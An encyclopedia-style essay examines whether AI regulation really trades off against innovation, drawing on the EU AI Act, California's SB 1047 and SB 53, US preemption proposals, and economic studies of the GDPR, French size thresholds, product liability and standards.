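# "Innovation versus regulation" as a false trade-off in AI policy debates

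## The claim that AI rules slow innovation, and where it has been made

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules slow innovation, so governments must choose between regulating the technology and letting it advance. Politicians, companies and think tanks have used this argument against the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. They have also used it to ask the US Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Other politicians and scholars reply that this is a false choice.

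Innovation here means new or improved products and methods that people bring into use. Economists can't count it directly, so they measure it through patents, research spending, venture funding or the number of new firms. Regulation means binding rules on what firms may build or sell and how they must behave. This definition excludes taxes and subsidies, though AI bills often combine them with regulation. SB 1047, for example, contained both safety duties and a plan for a public computing cluster.

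A trade-off exists when people can get more of one good thing only by giving up some of another. A false dilemma is an argument that presents two options as the only ones, or as mutually exclusive, when they are not. The same debate can contain both. Suppose a legislature passes a badly drafted law, and a better draft would protect the public more while costing firms less. Anyone who then tells voters to choose between safety and innovation is offering a false dilemma. Once the drafters have removed the waste, though, further gains in safety may well mean giving up some innovation.

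### Three versions of the claim

"Regulation slows innovation" can mean at least three things: that every AI rule slows innovation, that AI rules usually do, or that one particular rule, such as SB 1047, will. Speakers switch between these meanings, often by citing one law's poor record as a reason to reject a different law.

The claim that AI rules always slow innovation is false if even one binding AI rule left innovation unchanged or raised it. The claim that they usually slow innovation allows for such exceptions. To test it, a researcher would need a fair sample of rules and some way to estimate what would have happened without them. The claim that a particular rule will slow innovation is a forecast, and it depends on what the rule requires, which firms it covers and what those firms would have done anyway.

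If nine in ten AI rules slowed innovation, the universal claim would be false but the general claim would be true, and a legislator would have good reason to expect a new bill to slow innovation even before reading it. Refuting the universal claim therefore does not show that a particular rule would leave innovation unaffected. Showing that a specific rule would slow innovation also does not settle how to vote on it, because a short delay may be acceptable if the rule prevents a large harm.

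### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. According to Maarten Herbosch's 2026 law-review article *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, the Act bans some systems, such as those meant to manipulate people, and requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and manage risks. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, presents it as good for innovation. It argues that if AI can be trusted, the people who use it and the firms that build or deploy it will all benefit from a "safe and innovation-friendly environment". The reasoning is that customers adopt technology they trust and firms invest when they know what the law requires. But the Commission makes its larger promise, of more "uptake, investment and innovation", for the Act combined with support programmes, including the AI Factories, which give firms access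 to supercomputers. Public computing power could raise innovation even if the rules lowered it, so an increase under the whole package would not show that the rules helped.

US Vice President JD Vance made the opposite case at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025). According to VOA, he also attacked two older European laws, the Digital Services Act and the privacy regulation GDPR, which he said imposed endless legal compliance costs on smaller firms. The longer extracts in R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* show a more careful claim than the headlines did. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents. He was not claiming that all regulation slows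 innovation, because he also asked for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technologies".

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, went further than Vance. It blamed layers of European digital rules, including the new AI Act, for discouraging innovation and investment across the continent. The AI Act can explain little of the weakness R Street described, which goes back a quarter-century. The Act's high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, and although firms may hold back in anticipation of a law, they don't do so decades ahead.

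The European Commission has also made some concessions. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised at the same summit to "cut red tape", and the Commission later sought to delay the high-risk rules because the technical standards that explain them were late.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

In California the argument was about a single bill, SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required safety tests from companies building models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, Wiener's office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and stressed that the requirements would not apply to startups with less powerful models.

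Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Many venture capitalists also opposed it. They complained that it overreached for a technology still in its infancy and could stifle innovation in the state, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

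OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that California's AI industry was fuelling the state's economy and that the bill would "threaten that growth, slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Engineers who moved from San Francisco to Austin would take innovation out of California but not out of the United States, whereas firms delaying or dropping their models would reduce it for everyone. Kwon did not estimate either effect. OpenAI preferred federal rules, and he wrote that a federal set of policies, "rather than a patchwork of state laws, will foster innovation".

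Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). That was nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which he thought was a federal job, but he did not object to the contents of the plans. Wiener also dismissed the threat of an exodus as a "tired argument", since the bill applied to any company selling to Californians, wherever it had its offices (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). This is a good answer to the prediction that firms would move, but a weaker answer to another worry in Kwon's letter, which he took from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might not release models in California.

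The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill sorted models by their cost and computing power instead of by the danger of their use. He argued that it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system while ignoring small, specialised models that might prove as dangerous. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Yet he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. His concern for innovation is in some tension with his complaint about small models, because a law that also covered them would have put duties on many more firms.

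A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It followed the recommendations of an expert working group that Newsom had convened. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock observe in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, that such state laws largely oblige companies to publish documents they already produced voluntarily. That keeps compliance costs low, but it also limits how much the law changes what companies do. Newsom was choosing between two versions of regulation, a year apart, rather than between regulation and innovation, and he thought the second struck a better balance.

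### Federal preemption

In Washington, the dispute has been over who should write the rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The White House then tried other means, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order of December 11, 2025 assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also denied part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

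The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. One of those assumptions is that state laws slow adoption, so the estimate cannot be used as evidence that they do.

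In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and violations of the bill's safety requirements would carry liability of up to $1 million a day. Trahan said the plan would address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded that it turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

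The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats won a House majority in the November 2026 elections. On November 19 Trahan announced a switch to "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

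Much of the case for a single rulebook assumes that some rules help firms. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) contains dozens of pages of letters from businesses about the moratorium. In one, a group of startup founders wrote that a "50-state patchwork of laws will break startups", and supported the moratorium as a pause in which Congress could produce "clear, consistent standards". Their position is compatible with the view that every rule hurts firms and that one would hurt less than fifty. The Arizona Technology Council went further, writing that a unified federal approach would give businesses the "predictable regulatory environment needed to foster innovation". On that view, which comes from the industry itself, a national rule would help firms, so the claim that all AI rules slow innovation is false.

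The form of preemption therefore also matters. A moratorium without a federal standard removes state statutes but provides no certainty in their place. Herbosch adds that the moratorium would have left the common law intact, so courts in different states could have kept reaching different answers about liability for AI. Floor preemption sets a national standard but lets states set stricter rules, so the variation that the founders said would break them would continue.

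### Defenders and critics of the trade-off

Adam Thierer of R Street has defended the trade-off most fully. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he tells policymakers to choose between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, the law treats a new technology as harmful until it is proven safe. Under "permissionless innovation", entrepreneurs may build what they like unless someone shows that it does harm. Thierer concludes from economic history that "You will only get as much innovation as you allow."

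Thierer's evidence is the history of American communications. For most of the twentieth century, companies needed federal permission to broadcast, and regulators used that power in ways that shielded incumbents. He argues that licensing policy in the 1950s kept the DuMont company from growing into a national television network, and viewers waited another 30 years for Fox. Computing was "born free" by comparison, because Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a product. This is a strong argument against making firms ask permission before they enter a market. It applies much less to a duty to publish a safety plan, which keeps nobody out. Thierer also does not claim that all AI rules slow innovation. He accepts that AI needs some safeguards, and the tools he recommends include product recalls and consumer protection law, both of which bind firms.

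The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a similar line after the November elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) wrote that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation, but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. He saw this as an opening for light-touch rules that address the core concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation". If such rules exist, the trade-off applies to heavy-handed rules, not to regulation in general.

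By contrast, the British peer Chris Holmes, who has a bill on AI before the House of Lords, called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy" and "complete nonsense", as Hogg (2025) reported in *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*. He said "right-size regulation" is good for innovators, investors, citizens and consumers. But unless Holmes can say in advance what size is right, he can call any rule that hurts innovators the wrong size, and nothing could count against his claim.

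Herbosch makes a more exact argument. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had made a related case in 2024, in a paper that Democrats put into the record of the House hearing on the moratorium. Herbosch grants that regulation can hinder innovation, because compliance takes money from research and bans close off some products, but says it can also promote innovation through trust and legal certainty. He thinks the kind of rule matters most. Substantive requirements, which dictate how a system must perform or which techniques its makers may use, restrict innovation most. Procedural ones, such as keeping records and informing regulators, restrict it far less and still help victims prove their case. He concludes, unexpectedly for a critic of the trade-off, that good AI regulation "favors 'less' rather than 'more'". His evidence comes from an analysis of liability and discrimination law, not from data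 on what firms invent, and even he expects such regulation to hinder innovation slightly.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock also reject the trade-off, but they agree with Thierer on much of the history. They think the hands-off American approach to the early internet has aged better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate problems with home taping but which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Because rules are hard to undo and no one knows what advanced AI will be able to do, they advise governments to avoid overregulation for now and to invest heavily in the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

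They disagree with Thierer about whether governments should wait to regulate. They argue that building a competent regulator takes years, and that a government that starts only when the danger is plain will regulate in a panic, which would harm industry as well as the public. They therefore support early rules that gather information. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They admit that audits are a heavier burden than reports, and that forcing companies to publish trade secrets would slow innovation. Their case against the trade-off thus covers rules they chose for their light burden. They expect the same harms as Thierer does from a licensing regime that approved only systems already proven safe.

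## How rules can reduce innovation

Rules can reduce innovation in four main ways: by diverting money from research, delaying products, imposing fixed costs that weigh most on small firms, and leaving firms unsure what the law will require. Even people who think good rules help innovation accept much of this. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers and de Streel (2026) argue that regulation can open up markets for new technology, but warn that it can also take resources from research, keep new firms out and entrench incumbents.

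### The four channels

A firm that hires lawyers and auditors to comply with a rule has less money for engineers, but how much research it gives up depends on its finances. A large company with plenty of cash can pay for compliance and still fund every project it expects to be profitable. A startup that depends on its last funding round can't, so most of what it spends on compliance comes out of product development. Staff time can be scarce even in rich firms, because the engineers who built a system are often the only people who can document it.

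Delay costs money because a firm values income next year less than income today. At a discount rate of 10%, €1.10 in a year is worth €1 today.

An invented example shows how delay and fixed costs combine. Suppose a rule costs a firm €0.3 million and delays its product by a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Two firms have projects worth €10 million and €1 million in expected profits after development costs.

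| | Larger project | Smaller project |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the rule | €10 million | €1 million |
| Loss from a year's delay | €0.91 million | €0.09 million |
| Compliance cost | €0.30 million | €0.30 million |
| Value with the rule | €8.79 million | €0.61 million |
| Share of value lost | about 12% | about 39% |

The delay takes 9% from both projects. The compliance cost takes 3% from the larger project and 30% from the smaller one, so a rule that treats all firms alike can protect large ones from competition. The 9% figure for the delay may also be too low. If a product will be obsolete in three years regardless of when it launches, losing one of those years reduces its sales by closer to a third.

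Both projects lose value under the rule, but they are still profitable, and both firms would probably go ahead. The rule makes a project unprofitable only if it would be worth less than about €330,000 without it, so the effect on innovation depends on how many profitable projects are worth less than that.

Uncertainty about the cost of compliance can stop projects that would go ahead if the cost were known. Suppose the firm with the €1 million project thinks there is a four-in-five chance that compliance will cost €50,000 and a one-in-five chance that it will cost €1.3 million. The average is still €0.3 million. If the firm commits now and cannot back out, the project is worth €0.61 million on average, as before. If it waits a year for the regulator's guidance, and drops the project if the cost turns out to be high, the project is worth about €0.62 million. Waiting is slightly better, so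 the product comes out another year late or never. The regulator could avoid this loss without weakening the rule by publishing its guidance earlier.

### Venture funding after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), created uncertainty of this kind. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that startups did not know when they needed users' consent and when a "legitimate interest" in the data was enough, and that many of the large platforms they relied on announced their own plans only around the deadline. Jia, Jin and colleagues expected this to be harder for American investors to judge than for European ones.

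They tested this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't. Suppose monthly deals fell from 100 to 90 in Europe while they rose from 100 to 105 in the United States. The method assumes that European deals would also have risen by 5 without the law, so the estimated effect would be a fall of 15. That assumption is more believable if the two groups were following similar trends before the law. An earlier draft, *GDPR and Home Bias*, reports that deals in the two regions did so until the law took effect.

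After May 2018, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States, and the money invested fell by 13.2%. Deals by European investors also fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER, puts the loss of American money at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback eased over time.

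Anything else that hit Europe but not the United States in 2018 would distort this comparison. A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), therefore uses a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. The researchers measure how the gap between the two kinds of industry changed in Europe and subtract the change in the same gap in the United States. A general European slump would cancel out because it would hit both kinds of industry. A worldwide loss of interest in data companies would also cancel out, because it would hit both continents. The researchers found that, in Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds with US investors but no EU investors had a relative fall of 19.2%.

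This is good evidence that the GDPR deterred American investors, but the 19.2% does not measure a fall in total funding, let alone in innovation. Some Americans invested alongside Europeans instead. In the paper's first version, the probability that a European deal included both American and European investors rose by about 37%. The comparison with the United States may also exaggerate the loss, because moving one deal there from Europe widens the gap by two. An earlier paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), eases this concern somewhat. It found that European ventures raised less money in fewer deals compared with the rest of the world as well as with the United States, and that newer and data-related ventures suffered most.

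### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of total usage, so few people can have missed them. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would have stopped mainly the failures. Likewise, the €330,000 cut-off in the invented example is harmless only if firms can predict what their projects are worth.

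Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32%. That figure leaves out the value of better privacy. The share of new apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun before the law.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, two computer scientists at Oxford, think Google caused much of the drop. In *Response* (2022), they point out that Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. It was also getting better at catching copies of popular apps, which raise the number of products but aren't innovations. The total began to fall almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about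 a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect. That store had already been shrinking.

The disagreement is hard to settle because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected region to compare with. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same numbers.

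The fall in new apps is better evidence of the GDPR's effect than the disappearance of old ones. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot be the reason. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR clearly stopped some apps, but without a comparison group, nobody can say that it caused the whole 47% fall.

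### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

The most detailed evidence on regulation and firm size comes from France. When a firm there reaches 50 employees, labour law requires it to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied patents at 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one drops sharply just below 50 employees.

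Firms with 48 employees might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also tested how manufacturers responded when demand grew in their export markets. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, since a firm that doesn't want a fiftieth employee has little reason to invent a product that would require one.

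To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they built a model in which firms grow by inventing new product lines and the labour rules act as a tax, τ, on the profits of every firm with 50 or more employees. In this model, a firm well above the 50-employee threshold innovates, per product line, at (1 − τ)² times the rate of a firm well below it. The exponent of 2 comes from an outside estimate of how quickly the returns to research spending diminish. In the data, the increase in patents with firm size was 0.949 times as steep above the threshold as below it. Setting (1 − τ)² equal to 0.949 gives a τ of about 0.026, so the rules are equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits.

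Firms just below the threshold have a stronger reason not to innovate, because adding one more product would make the tax apply to all their existing products too. A firm of 50 employees has about 14 product lines in the model, so the factor becomes (1 − 14τ)², or about 0.4. Such a firm would innovate roughly 60% less than without the rules.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, and only about a tenth from fewer new firms. The drop in innovation below 50 employees is clear in the data, but the 5.7% figure depends heavily on the estimated tax. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for statistical error in that estimate, the middle half of their results ranged from about 1% to 10%.

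The loss was also confined to incremental patents. The drop was barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. A firm that is going to cross the 50-employee threshold anyway does better with an invention big enough to take it well past that size. Allowing for this difference between small and large inventions lowers the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%, because small improvements add up.

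These labour rules make it more expensive to employ people, whereas AI laws mostly regulate products and how firms develop them. The study also measures only the rules' harms. Aghion and colleagues note that the rules may have benefits, such as better insurance for workers and more trust between workers and employers, but leave it to later research to weigh these against the lost innovation.

### Size thresholds in AI laws

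AI laws use size thresholds to spare small firms the fixed costs, but the French results suggest that a threshold can itself discourage growth. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill would also have covered firms that trained such a model further, if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds would have spared startups with less powerful models, as Wiener's office had promised. But because the thresholds applied to models rather than firms, a startup that raised enough money to train one very large model would have been covered even if it had no revenue.

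SB 53 also has two thresholds, but they work separately. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Most of the other duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this figure includes affiliated companies, so a firm cannot avoid these duties by splitting up. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

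The revenue threshold probably deters very little growth. A French firm can avoid hiring a fiftieth employee by using overtime or outsourcing, but an AI company would have to turn customers away to stay under $500 million in revenue. Compliance would have to be very expensive to make that worthwhile. Even at $3 million a year, ten times the figure in the invented example, it would cost only 0.6% of revenue at the threshold.

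A computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop training just short of it. Under SB 53, a smaller company gains little by doing so, since crossing the threshold brings few duties until the company's revenue is large. SB 1047 would have given developers a stronger reason to stay below its thresholds, because a model that crossed both would have needed safety tests. A company planning to spend $105 million on training might well have cut the budget to $99 million, though one planning to spend $1 billion would not have.

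Thresholds can also become outdated. Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to change the computing threshold but not the dollar amounts, so the bill would have reached smaller companies as training budgets grew. SB 53 instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

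These laws exempt small firms, so the fixed costs fall on the large companies that such costs would otherwise protect. That may help explain why some of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, but not why many venture capitalists did. Investors may have opposed it because they value a startup for what it might become. When Aghion and colleagues changed their model so that owners looked further ahead, the drop in innovation below the threshold became shallower but started at smaller firms. An exempt startup can still lose some value because of duties it would face if it succeeded.

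## How rules can increase or redirect innovation

The best-known argument that rules can help innovation comes from Michael Porter, a Harvard scholar of business strategy. In a 1991 article on environmental policy, he argued that tough standards can push firms to invent. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

### The Porter hypothesis

The hypothesis has three versions. In the narrow version, rules steer innovation in a particular direction without necessarily increasing it. In the weak version, they cause some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. In the strong version, that innovation makes firms productive enough to repay the cost of compliance.

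Suppose a law limits the fumes from a paint factory. If the owner moves two engineers from developing new paints to developing filters, the narrow version holds. If the owner hires two extra engineers for the filters, the weak version also holds. The strong version holds only if the new filters save so much solvent that the factory earns more than before the law.

Meyers and de Streel judge that the narrow and weak versions have reasonable support, mostly from studies of environmental rules. The strong version is more controversial. Some reviews that pool many studies support it, while other scholars call the evidence inconclusive. Support for even the weak version depends on how economists measure innovation. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that environmental standards raised firms' research spending but did not necessarily lead to more patents, according to Galasso and Luo's *When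 does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019).

Another objection to the strong version is that a firm should not need a law to make an invention that would pay for itself. Porter answered that companies get stuck in their habits and need outside pressure. Meyers and de Streel take the stricter view that a rule can raise innovation only if it corrects a market failure, meaning a situation in which firms pursuing their own profit leave worthwhile things undone. For example, telephone companies once tightly controlled which devices customers could connect to their networks. Rules that opened the networks let other firms introduce new equipment and services.

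Firms also need something better to switch to. Carbon prices encouraged green technology because renewable energy and electric alternatives were already emerging. Without these options, Meyers and de Streel argue, the prices would have worked mainly as a tax. Strictness matters too. Studies often find that very weak rules create paperwork without changing what firms do, and that very strict ones drive firms out of the market.

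Meyers and de Streel warn that very little research tests the Porter hypothesis on digital rules. They suspect it holds less often for these rules, because digital technology changes unpredictably and regulators cannot measure a loss of privacy as they measure carbon. European lawmakers hoped the GDPR would create a European privacy technology industry, but the United States now leads that field. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind their paper, though Meyers and de Streel also advise scepticism when large incumbents ask for deregulation and smaller firms oppose it.

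Some advocates of AI rules are less cautious, such as Abiri (2025), who writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that environmental standards "did not kill the auto industry; they created Tesla and BYD". But both companies also benefited from subsidies, and carmakers could switch to electric motors, which already existed. An AI rule would be likely to have the same result only if AI developers had a comparable alternative to switch to.

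### Direction and amount

Suppose an AI company has 100 researchers, with 90 working on making models more capable and 10 on making them harder to misuse. A safety rule leads the company to move 20 people from the first group to the second. It spends as much on research as before and may file as many patents, so the usual measures of innovation may show no change. The move is an improvement if the added research on misuse is worth more than the capability research it replaces, but patent counts don't measure that.

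Lawsuits over medical devices have redirected innovation. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Each major set of lawsuits concerned one type of device and lasted about seven years on average. During that time, firms sued by patients were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type, but applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

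The lawsuits redirected innovation without changing the total number of patents, but for several years they reduced the number of new products that reached patients.

Rules can also favour small inventions over large ones. Meyers and de Streel cite the legal scholars Pierre Larouche and Yingchao Yu, who argue that firms facing an approval process concentrate on inventions likely to pass it. A small improvement is usually easier to prove safe than something radically new. The French labour rules had the opposite effect, discouraging incremental patents while barely affecting the most cited ones.

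### Trust

Buyers who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one may avoid both. Makers of safe products then lose sales and have less reason to develop them. A mandatory safety test for every product can correct this market failure if buyers trust the results.

The clearest evidence comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses a difference between European and American rules. Europe and the United States both required evidence that a stent was safe, but the United States also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial. Manufacturers typically started selling in Europe well before they had American approval, so Grennan and Town could study how European doctors responded as the American trials went on.

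European doctors used stents that were tested in American trials more over time, and their use became less erratic. Neither change occurred with stents outside the trials, although doctors had initially been about equally unsure of both groups. Doctors learned almost nothing about quality from using the stents, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes. The market was therefore not resolving doctors' uncertainty about quality without the trials.

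The American requirement left doctors with fewer stents and delayed their access to new ones. Doctors in the United States could choose from 11 stents on average, against 39 in Europe, and stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. Grennan and Town built a model to weigh these losses against the benefit of better information. In the model, the total benefit to buyers and sellers was greatest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, which is close to American policy. The model also predicts that the European market would shrink significantly if no testing were required.

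The stricter rule led to fewer new products but more use of the ones that passed. Whether that counts as more innovation depends on whether one measures inventions or their use. A required test will not increase use if it does not measure what buyers care about, because firms pay for the test and buyers still stay away. Testing is also harder for AI because a developer may update a model every few weeks, whereas a stent stays the same after its trial.

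Opinion surveys can show that people support AI rules, but not whether those rules would lead them to use AI more. In *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) report from a survey in six countries that citizens do not favour deregulating AI. But someone can want strict rules and still use a chatbot every day without them. To measure the effect on adoption, researchers would need a comparison like the one for stents, such as comparing hospitals' purchases of AI tools that had passed a required test with their purchases of similar tools that had not.

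### Liability

Liability law makes firms pay for harm their products cause. Without it, customers and bystanders bear much of the cost of a dangerous product, and the manufacturer has too little reason to invent a safer one. But if a firm cannot tell how much it might have to pay, or could lose far more than the product earns, it may stop selling the product.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability raised the intensity of research spending by 15% among large American manufacturers at the average level of liability costs, but reduced innovation at very high levels. They measured these costs through insurance. The link between liability and research was stronger for products than for manufacturing methods, as one would expect if firms were designing safer products. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at one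 time, so other differences between risky and safe industries may explain part of the result.

Galasso and Luo found similar evidence in an earlier study, which they recount in their 2024 paper. Medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, compared with other states. Doctors who worried less about lawsuits may have had less reason to buy devices that made treatment safer.

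The risk of heavy liability can lead suppliers to leave a market, as happened with medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of polymers and silicone began to withdraw from the whole implant market, because implants were a small part of their business and even a modest risk of enormous damages outweighed the profit.

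Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have reduced demand. After 1990, patents on the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' research on polymers did not decline, so a study of DuPont alone would have missed the damage. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

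In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo consider the recovery only illustrative, but it suggests that a clear limit on liability can bring suppliers and inventors back.

They think the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where large suppliers may serve many startups that would go bankrupt if they lost a big lawsuit. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model might refuse to sell to medical startups. But the 1998 exemption is an imperfect precedent, because DuPont did not design the jaw implants, whereas an AI developer shapes how its model behaves and can often make it safer. Exempting the developer would remove one of its reasons to do so. A cap on damages would keep some of that incentive while letting the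 developer and its insurers estimate the worst case.

### Standards

Firms sometimes delay investing in a product because it is useful only if others build compatible ones. A phone maker does not want to develop phones for one type of network if operators may choose another. Economists call this a coordination failure, and a mandatory standard can resolve it by committing everyone to the same technology.

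The usual European example is GSM, a standard for mobile phone networks. European engineers developed it during the 1980s, working closely with Nokia and Ericsson, and the EU then mandated it. The United States let several standards compete. According to Meyers and de Streel, the single European market gave Nokia and Ericsson the scale to become world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. This is one case with no good comparison group, and the success of two European firms does not show that innovation increased worldwide. A standard can also lock in inferior technology if governments impose it too early. Critics feared this when the EU required a common USB-C charger, although no better charger seems to have appeared elsewhere.

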